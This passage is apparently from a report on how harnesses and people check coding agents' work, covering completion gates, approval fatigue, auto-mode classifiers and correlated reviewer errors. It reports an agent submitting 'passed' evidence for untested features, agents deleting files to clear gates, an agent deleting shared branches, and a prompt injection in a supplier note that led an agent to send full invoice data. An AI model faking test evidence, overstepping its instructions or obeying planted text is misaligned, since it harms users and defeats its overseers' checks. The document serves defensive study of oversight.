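- **Met.** The harness clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible.** The harness clears the goal and records it as failed.

This is a real gate, because the agent can't end the run just by claiming completion. But the small model can't run commands or open files, so it can read the figure of 118 ms only if the agent has printed the benchmark's output. Otherwise, it has nothing to compare with the agent's claim that the checkout is now fast enough. Anthropic therefore advises users to write a condition that the agent's output can demonstrate, to name the command that should prove it, and to list anything that must not change, such as the other test files. A well-written condition helps against unsupported claims, but it is less help when the agent runs a real test of the wrong thing, as the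 AdaLoRA agent did with its toy model.

A Stop hook can avoid this dependence on the conversation. For the checkout page, a script could rerun the benchmark and the correctness tests each time the agent tries to stop. If the script ends with exit code 2, the agent has to continue and receives the script's error message as an explanation. A similar hook can stop the agent from marking an item on its task list as completed. For checks that need judgment, a hook can start a subagent that reads files and uses tools, although Anthropic still labels this option experimental.

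Such a gate can still let an agent stop when it shouldn't. By default, most error codes other than 2 let the agent stop. Many test programs report a failed test with exit code 1, so a hook that only runs the tests could detect a failure and still let the agent finish. The developer has to convert the result to code 2 or set the hook to block on any failure. According to Anthropic, the harness also overrides a Stop hook once it has made the agent continue eight times in a row without a tool call in between. This prevents an endless loop, but an agent that keeps repeating that it is done will eventually be allowed to stop. Developers can raise the limit.

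In Codex, the agent itself marks the goal as complete. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the goal's text is both the starting prompt and the standard for completion, so a vague request also produces a vague standard. The agent must audit its work before marking the goal complete. According to *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026), it turns the objective into concrete deliverables, lists the evidence for each requirement, inspects the actual files and test output, and verifies that it has covered everything.

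The harness keeps the agent going between turns, but the audit is an instruction to the agent, not a gate. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition". Such an audit can catch a forgotten requirement, but it probably helps less when the agent has misunderstood the task. The openJiuwen agent, for example, checked its console chip seven more times with the same faulty comparison.

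Codex limits the agent's control over a goal's status. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis of the source code, reports that the agent can mark a goal only as complete or blocked. The user or the system controls every other change, such as marking a goal as out of budget, a separate status that OpenAI does not count as complete.

Claude Code differs in letting the user write a limit into the condition. If the condition is "all tests pass, or stop after 20 turns", the small model could return "met" because 20 turns have passed. Someone who reads only the status might then mistake an unfinished task for a finished one.

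In another arrangement, the agent presents evidence but doesn't decide whether the goal is complete. LangChain's *update_goal*, a reference page from a company that makes software for building agents, describes a tool the agent can use to report that it is blocked or has finished. When the agent reports that it has finished, the tool only stores evidence for a separate grading step, and the goal completes when it passes that step.

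### Evidence for the current version

Even a decisive test result can't show that a task is complete if the work has changed since the test. Suppose the checkout agent runs the correctness tests and they all pass. It then tidies up a function, accidentally breaks discount codes and stops. The passing result is still in the run record, but the agent never tested the version it is handing over. A model that reads the conversation may miss this because the edit looks minor and the test result is real.

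The simplest remedy is to run the tests again when the agent tries to stop, as a Stop hook can. If the tests take hours, the harness can instead link each result to the exact files it covers:

1. When the tests run, the harness computes a digest of the project's files. A digest is a short code calculated from the files' contents, and in practice any edit changes it.
2. The harness stores this digest with the test result.
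3. When the agent claims completion, the harness computes the digest again.
4. If the two digests match, the result still applies. If they differ, the harness refuses the claim and asks for a new test.

Reviews have the same problem, because a reviewer may approve a patch that the agent has since replaced with another of the same name. The problem can also begin before any agent starts work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a controller program that gave several agents the wrong version of a project. Such an agent can report accurately on its own copy and still be wrong about the project, so a gate has to inspect the copy itself.

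A gate can also run before the evidence is ready. Claude Code skips the `/goal` evaluation until a turn ends with no command or subagent still running in the background.

### What enforcement adds to a review

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of enforcing these rules. Its harness treats everything an agent reports as a claim, and marks work as reviewed, tested or done only if a program can verify evidence that is fresh and belongs to the current version of the code.

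They ran different versions of an agent loop on 1,800 injected cases each. They counted how often a loop carried forward work that passed the visible checks but failed hidden ones:

| Version of the loop | Bad work carried forward | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop with a compute budget | 31 | 1.7% |
| Comparison loop with nearly the same compute as the gated loop | 14 | 0.8% |
| Gated loop with enforced review | 2 | 0.1% |

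The gated loop reduced these errors by 1.6 percentage points compared with the plain loop (95% interval 0.8 to 2.5). Huang and colleagues associate the further drop from 14 to 2 with enforcing the review rather than just adding a reviewer.

The gate removed more than 90% of the errors, but errors were rare even in the plain loop. Whether a gate is worth adding therefore depends on how much harm an error would do. It is probably justified for a payment system, but may not be for a prototype.

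The experiment used one model family and only 24 tasks. Each condition had 1,800 cases, an average of 75 per task, so a few unusual tasks could account for much of the difference. The count covers only bad work that got through, not good work that the gate held up.

### Gates that accept faulty work

A gate can enforce only what its check detects. The most dependable gates use an exact check, like the one in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). The agent writes proofs about software, and the harness submits each one to Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, which alone determines whether the proof passes. If Coq rejects a proof, the harness returns the failing step and the error to the agent. This continues until Coq accepts a proof or the agent runs out of attempts.

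Most gates rely on task-specific scripts, which can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined the gates in their own catalogue of agent loops. They found 47 that passed when the thing they were supposed to check was absent, all in code that had already passed review and shipped. Some would let an agent finish at once by deleting the file it was supposed to repair.

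One gate was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched the text for citations using a pattern built from its own list of genuine ones. If an agent invented a case from a series of court reports that wasn't on the list, the pattern didn't match it, so the gate let the citation through unchecked.

A different fault arises when the agent supplies the evidence for its own approval. A gate might require a response time below 120 ms but read the figure from a file that the agent can edit. *Nidus* (2026), which describes a system for controlling engineering work by agents, reports that one agent submitted evidence with the status "passed" for features it had never tested. The system's server now computes a digest of the test files itself, in a step that agents cannot access. Such a digest identifies only the tests, so a gate also needs a record of which version of the code they ran on.

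Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their repaired gates on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the gates accepted none. But they had used the same collection to guide the repairs. When they kept the gates fixed and introduced new kinds of damage, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged work. A developer who repairs a gate until it catches every known fault can overfit it, much as an agent can overfit its code to visible tests.

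A gate can also miss faults if the agent writes the tests it enforces, because those tests can reflect the agent's misunderstanding of the task. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three software services. Tests written by a model in a fresh context detected more of these faults than the original agent's tests did. Switching to a model from another provider did not increase detection further, so the fresh context seems to have mattered more than the choice of model.

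The independent tests occasionally specified the wrong answer. A wrong test wastes some of the agent's time if its result is only advice, but it can keep correct work from ever finishing if the agent has to pass it. Sion and April therefore leave the release decision to a person. They also recommend showing the agent an example of each failure but not the tests themselves, so that it can't fit its code to them.

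Bhardwaj and colleagues require work to pass both a harness's programmed gate and an AI review. A mistaken or manipulated reviewer therefore can't let through anything the program rejects, but it can block correct work that the program would have accepted.

### Reviews that never properly took place

A harness must also detect whether a check took place. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, studied a system in which one provider's coding agent reviews answers from another provider's agent. The review is advisory and arrives after the answer, so it can't block anything. But the system still has to record whether each review was complete, and a gate would need the same information.

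Xu and Chen found three ways in which their software recorded a failed review as complete:

- The reviewer received only part of the material but still returned a favourable verdict. In one test, it had received just 1% of the input.
- Someone cancelled the review while the reviewer's program was closing.
- The reviewer's program reported an error when it ended, but it had already produced a properly formatted verdict.

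Xu and Chen found the last fault after they started collecting data for a larger study. Their software had not stored whether each reviewer's program ended with an error, so they couldn't tell which observations were affected, if any. They excluded all 25 completed observations from the analysis and started again.

Losing such reviews would hurt a user who relied on them. In an earlier pilot, the reviewer found a substantive problem in eight of 20 answers (40%), according to a model that judged the findings against the source code. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, from 19% to 64%.

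A gate needs a third result, "no valid verdict", for reviews that fail to produce an approval or a rejection. Treating the failure as an approval would let through work that nobody had examined, and treating it as a rejection might lead the agent to revise correct work. With the third result, the harness can keep the gate closed while it repeats the review or asks a person. By default, most Claude Code hooks instead let the agent proceed when the hook has an error.

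It isn't always obvious whether the work or the check has failed. For example, a program may be unable to read a file because the agent wrote it badly, or because the file holds the gate's own settings and someone damaged it. Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as a failure of the work if the agent was allowed to write the file, and as a failure of the check if the file was off limits to the agent. The harness already needs a list of protected files to prevent tampering, so it can use that list to tell the two cases apart without asking the agent.

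### When the gate lets nothing through

Strict gates can also prevent an agent from finishing. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which only one program can change the official status of a task. The program makes the change only if the report it receives matches the current task, the exact version of the code and the agent assigned to the work.

They compared LoopSkill with two simpler arrangements on 20 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. Each run had 30 minutes, and hidden tests judged the resulting code. Two runs produced no valid score:

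| Arrangement | Correct code |
|---|---|
| One ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| One coding agent and a separate reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

None of the 19 scored LoopSkill runs reached its official final state, because the harness blocked all seven correct results along with the 12 wrong ones. Its final status was therefore as uninformative as Liu's rule that always returns "continue".

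The failures had little to do with code quality. Eight runs failed because the agent's report was in the wrong format or did not match the recorded version of the code. Six failed during setup, mostly because of invalid requests or identifiers. Three ended while the harness was trying to recover a lost message, and two ended because an agent broke a rule.

The language model had to copy long identifiers and digests into requests that allowed no errors. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each request right, it gets ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. The extra steps also used up part of the 30 minutes, which may explain why LoopSkill also produced less correct code.

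The comparison is weak evidence that LoopSkill makes agents worse at coding. Zhao and colleagues planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing interim results, so they treat the findings as exploratory. On the 18 issues where both arrangements had a valid score, the agent with a reviewer solved four that LoopSkill failed, and LoopSkill solved none that the agent with a reviewer failed. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.125). The finding that no run reached the final state is much clearer, at least for this version of LoopSkill and this time limit.

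Zhao and colleagues would keep the strict matching but have ordinary software fill in the identifiers, version numbers and digests. The model would still decide how to fix the code and respond to a review. This would remove the most common source of rejections without letting outdated evidence through. They haven't tested this design yet. Tasks that last for hours would need a separate study, since lost messages and outdated reports are more likely in them.

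## Human approval before a result takes effect

A program can stop an agent from finishing while its tests fail. An approval gate has a person make the decisions a program can't, such as whether a faster checkout page justifies a second database. That person may also catch errors that no test covers. But people who get many requests tend to approve nearly all of them, and it is hard to tell whether they have read them.

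### Permission for an action and acceptance of the work

Human approval can mean either permission for a single action during a run or acceptance of the finished work. For example, the checkout agent might ask permission to install a profiling tool, and the run continues once the user answers. When the work is finished, a maintainer looks at the code change and its test results and decides whether to accept the change by merging it.

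Neither decision can replace the other. A user can reasonably permit every command in a run that still ends at 135 ms. A maintainer can also accept a flawless change without knowing that the agent uploaded customer data to a public website while making it, and by then refusing to merge the change would not get the data back.

Sometimes a person can approve an action and check the result in the same step. When an AI customer-service agent asks to issue a refund, the person reviewing the request has a last chance to check the result before the money is sent.

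According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject only 3% of requests to perform a single action but 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. A plan isn't finished work, but in both cases the user has to judge a whole approach. Users may reject more plans partly because they read them more closely, although a plan also contains more to disagree with than a routine command.

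### Sorting actions by the harm they can do

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a run, so most harnesses ask about only some of them. The main considerations are whether the user could undo the action and how much it could affect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system, which sorts actions as follows:

- **Allowed.** The agent can read and search files and edit files inside the project folder. Version control lets the user review and reverse these edits later.
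- **Checked by a classifier.** A language model examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
- **Blocked.** The classifier refuses actions that would, for example, destroy data, weaken security or send private files elsewhere without the user's authorisation. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method.
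- **Referred to a person.** After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness asks the user.

In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server. The system blocks this because the deletion is hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The first version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it. A request to tidy up a code change, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

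No single way of sorting actions will suit everyone. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those, about 56% would never give an agent administrator access to their machine, and 23% would never let it delete files.

Better tools can also make an action reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The agent can then delete or overwrite files without asking first. The user must still approve before the agent reads a sensitive file, such as a private key, because nobody can undo a leak.

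On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage stayed in the separate copy, where the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without the system, and needed less input from the user. This design replaces many small permissions with one approval at the end, when the user can see what the agent changed.

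### How closely people read permission requests

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests in Anthropic's first account of auto mode and 97% in its August 2026 account. These figures alone don't show that users were careless, because someone who reads every request carefully will still approve nearly all of them if nearly all are safe.

To test whether people pay attention to what they approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed.

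Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with habituation, in which people pay less attention to a request the more often they see it. It could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who click through requests quickly may be more likely to reach 50.

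The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default, which it did that month for most individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

People's own accounts are more favourable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people may not notice or admit that they have become less careful.

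Some users stop reviewing requests altogether. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to go ahead automatically. In 31, the request didn't include enough information for the user to judge it (six reports involved both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

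In most of the 105 cases nobody reviewed the action, so these reports don't show that careful review fails. They also can't show how often approval prevents harm, because people rarely report accidents that were avoided. But they suggest that a harness that asks for approval too often can drive users to turn the requests off.

### What the approval screen shows

A careful person can still approve a harmful action if the approval request leaves out the evidence against it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename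 looks harmless, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person decided on six harmless and six harmful requests, for a total of 960 decisions:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
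| The description and the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The invoice request on the last screen shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor, but not whether this breaks the user's instructions.

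The last two screens contain the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of organising the evidence. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the organised screen and 39 of 120 with the plain log. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the harmful approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the organised screen may not help at all. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. The evidence that extra information helps is stronger, since harmful approvals fell by 22.5 points between the first screen and the log.

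Better screens take longer to review, which matters when harmful requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the organised screen would prevent about three harmful approvals compared with the short description. It would also lead people to refuse about 58 more harmless requests and take them nearly five more hours. That may be worthwhile for payments or data transfers but not for every command.

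The screen also depends on software that finds the relevant steps. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, missing about one in nine. When it misses one, a reviewer who trusts the summary might approve a harmful request with more confidence.

### When more requests make approval less safe

If attention falls with each request, asking about more actions could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A language model gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score, and the harness refers every action above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

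max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of requests handled so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. The harness may not refer them, or it may refer them to a reviewer who is too tired to notice. Referring more actions reduces the first error but increases the second, so the safest setting lies somewhere in between:

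| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the harness refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and the attacker used 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time if the harness referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never if it referred 26%.

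No people took part in this study. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The reviewer in the model never recovers with rest, and the actions were unusually hard to classify, so the error rates are much higher than a normal workload would produce. In the model, a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in a session. If people miss most dangerous actions even when fresh, sending them fewer requests will help less than it does in the model.

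### Approving agents' code: habit or earned trust

Reviewers are asked to accept finished work less often than they are asked for permission, but they can get used to it too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in open-source projects, and split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

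The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The approval rate rose most among people reviewing GitHub Copilot's changes, by 9.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.8 to 12.3). For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the data are consistent with no change. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the first and last tenth of their reviews.

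Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation. Their main argument is that people who had simply come to trust an agent would approve more of its work but inspect it just as thoroughly. Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to reduce their comments the most.

Comments reflect the faults a reviewer reports as well as the effort they put in, which weakens that argument. All four agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, careful reviewers would find less to criticise and approve more of it, producing the same pattern. Reviewers could also reasonably spend less time checking a source that has proved reliable.

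Other results make a general drop in standards unlikely. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose. The typical size of agents' changes stayed about the same, so smaller changes don't explain the increase. However, both results are as consistent with better agents as with habit. The study didn't measure code quality over time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

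### Twice the output with less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The number of merged changes per developer roughly doubled, but the share of changes that reverted earlier work declined slightly. One would expect that share to rise if less scrutiny were letting much more bad code through.

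Meanwhile, human review became much thinner. The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle:

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

This is evidence against the view that less human review quickly leads to worse code. Much of the lost review may have added little, or the AI reviewers may have replaced it well enough. The study can't separate these explanations because both changes happened at once.

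But reversions are a narrow measure of quality. They miss unnoticed bugs and bugs that an engineer fixes with a new change instead of undoing the old one. They also miss code that works but will be hard to maintain, which is one reason maintainers rejected test-passing fixes in METR's study. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same developer within 14 days of an AI-written change and found no unusual increase. They could not tell whether those fixes concerned the same code, so they treat this result as only suggestive.

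The number of reverted changes can also grow even when their share is stable. Reversions per developer rose about 1.4-fold, while all changes rose about 1.8-fold. The company's customers may therefore have encountered more faulty changes than before, even though the average change was no more likely to be reverted.

Human review has also fallen outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code changes in open-source AI projects. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%. For AI-written changes in general, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other changes, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor.

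### A gate that loosens in stages

An organisation can start by approving everything and then relax the gate as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physician oversight has three stages:

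1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

Only the first stage is an approval gate. In the second, a physician can correct a bad prescription, but the patient may already have used it. In the third, most errors will reach patients without a physician seeing them. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the physician would have only about an 18% chance of finding an error in a given week.

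The early stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. Even after 500 cases without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 0.7%. A serious problem that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. The short list of mild treatments therefore matters as much as the stages, because it limits the harm from errors that the reviews miss.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at 12 months from launch. It relaxes certain rules for the company but is not a state endorsement of its AI.

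The first stage of an earlier Utah pilot showed how often physicians agreed with an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Without their review, the system would have renewed prescriptions against physicians' judgment in about 6 or 7 of every 100 cases. The physicians worked for the company and the sample was small, so these figures are a rough guide. The state has started an independent review.

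Software teams can also relax oversight gradually, but a good record with one kind of action is weak evidence about another. Stephanie Jarmak notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that hundreds of successful service restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace passwords. Jarmak recommends keeping a separate record for each kind of action, including what the reviewer changed before approving it. Suppose a reviewer approves every database query, but only after correcting its date range. The approval rate is 100%, but every query would have been wrong without the reviewer's correction. Jarmak would always require human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects, however good the agent's record.

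### What makes an approval real

A recorded approval protects users only if the reviewer could have spotted a fault and stopped the work. To do that, the reviewer needs evidence, time and the authority to refuse.

The evidence should let the reviewer test the agent's claim. For the checkout page, a benchmark the maintainer can rerun is more useful than a paragraph on why the new code is faster. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people were less likely to accept wrong AI answers when the answers were easier to check. Explanations helped when they made checking easier. These experiments predate agents that work for hours, so the effect may differ for long, complicated changes.

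Reviewers also need enough time for the number of requests they get. At the 33 seconds per decision that people took with the organised screen, 200 requests would take almost two hours. An organisation that expects one person to do this alongside a full day's work will probably get hasty approvals. It can reduce the load by allowing reversible actions without approval and requiring approval only for the few that matter.

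Finally, a refusal has to stop the action. Jarmak built a queue to hold an agent's actions for human approval, but an audit later found ways around it. Some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, so an action could take effect without approval. Reviewers who can refuse may also have good reasons not to, such as a manager's target for the number of merged changes.

The best way to test human approval is to occasionally insert a request with a planted fault, without telling reviewers which one it is, and record whether they refuse it. The harness must keep the fault from taking effect even if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic did this by changing only the text that its testers saw. The team should also track how often reviewers refuse sound work.

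The planted faults should resemble the errors that agents make. A reviewer who notices a command to erase a disk may still miss a small mistake in a refund. Testing with only a few faults also gives a rough estimate of the reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%.

Repeating the planted-fault test over several months can help show whether a reviewer is approving more of an agent's work out of habit or because the agent has earned trust. If the reviewer still catches planted faults as often as before, the agent has probably improved. If the reviewer catches fewer, habit is the more likely explanation, and the team should reduce the number of approval requests or bring in another reviewer.

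## How much reliability several layers add together

Tests, AI reviewers and people all let some wrong work through, so many teams use several checks in a row. How much this helps depends on whether the later checks catch errors that the earlier ones miss.

### Checks in series

Suppose work must pass two checks that err independently, with false acceptance rates a₁ and a₂ and false rejection rates r₁ and r₂. Both checks accept a wrong piece of work with probability a₁a₂, which is lower than either rate alone. At least one check rejects a correct piece with probability 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), which is close to r₁ + r₂ when both rates are small.

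Take the lenient reviewer from the section on AI reviewers, which accepts 95% of correct work and 80% of wrong work. If 70 of 100 pieces are correct, adding a second reviewer like it has these effects:

| Reviewers | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Share of accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66.5 | 24.0 | 73% |
| Two with independent errors | 63.2 | 19.2 | 77% |
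| Two with identical errors | 66.5 | 24.0 | 73% |

Even if their errors were independent, it would take 13 such reviewers to raise the last figure above 95%, and together they would reject about half of the correct work. A single reviewer who accepts only 5% of wrong work does better than all 13 combined.

Reviewers' errors are rarely independent, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the wrong work has obvious faults, which each reviewer misses 60% of the time, and the other half has subtle faults that every reviewer misses. A single reviewer still accepts 80% of wrong work. Two reviewers accept 68%, rather than the 64% expected if their errors were independent, and adding more reviewers can never bring the figure below 50%. If their false rejections remain independent, only about 71% of the work accepted by 13 of these reviewers would be correct, which is hardly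 better than with no review.

### Why checks share errors

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

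After each of the 27 programs had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs. Of the 27, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

One shared fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. They do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already debugged. They caution that the result may not extend to other programs.

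*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using 5 harnesses and 3 programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with an expected 115 if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several harnesses.

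A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. More than half of the original failures came from one very bad program, which the other two in a trio could outvote. Voting removed the errors of individual programs but left most of the errors they shared. In the 32% of trios that still failed, the average was about 416 failures, close to the 419 inputs on which the same programs repeatedly failed together.

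Models share errors on other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing two weak reviewers with two strong ones may make their errors less independent.

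Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much a panel of AI judges loses this way. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven model families had a correlation of 0.39 when they judged how one sentence relates to another, so they were worth only 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no panel of any size could exceed about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

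The study's answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. The correlation may also differ for reviews of agents' work. With a correlation of 0.4, the two reviewers in the earlier example would reach 75%, halfway between the results for identical and independent errors.

Asking the same model again can add even less reliability. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 audit of AI judges, found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by small Qwen models. By Kohli's formula, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 count as 1.04 independent votes.

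### Retrying until a check accepts

A harness can also have the agent retry until its work passes the existing check, instead of adding another one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that retrying can't remove the check's false acceptances. A rejection only leads to another attempt, so if every attempt is equally likely to be correct, the first accepted one is no more reliable than work accepted without retries, however many attempts it takes. With the lenient reviewer above, 73% of accepted work is correct with or without retries.

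Retrying can make accepted work less reliable, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a check accepts 95% of correct work and 20% of wrong work. An agent has 50 easy tasks, where each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, where each attempt succeeds 5% of the time. With one attempt per task, the check accepts about 45 correct results and 11 wrong ones, so 81% of the accepted work is correct. If the agent retries each task until the check accepts a result, it ends up with about 59 correct results and 41 wrong ones. Most of the extra results come from hard tasks, where an attempt is more likely to produce a wrong answer that passes the check than a correct answer.

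Whether the extra results are worth having depends on how much harm an error does. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming problems, using each benchmark's original tests to check the programs and a larger set of tests to judge whether they were correct. When they applied a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. It could be zero for weak models when the penalty was high. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

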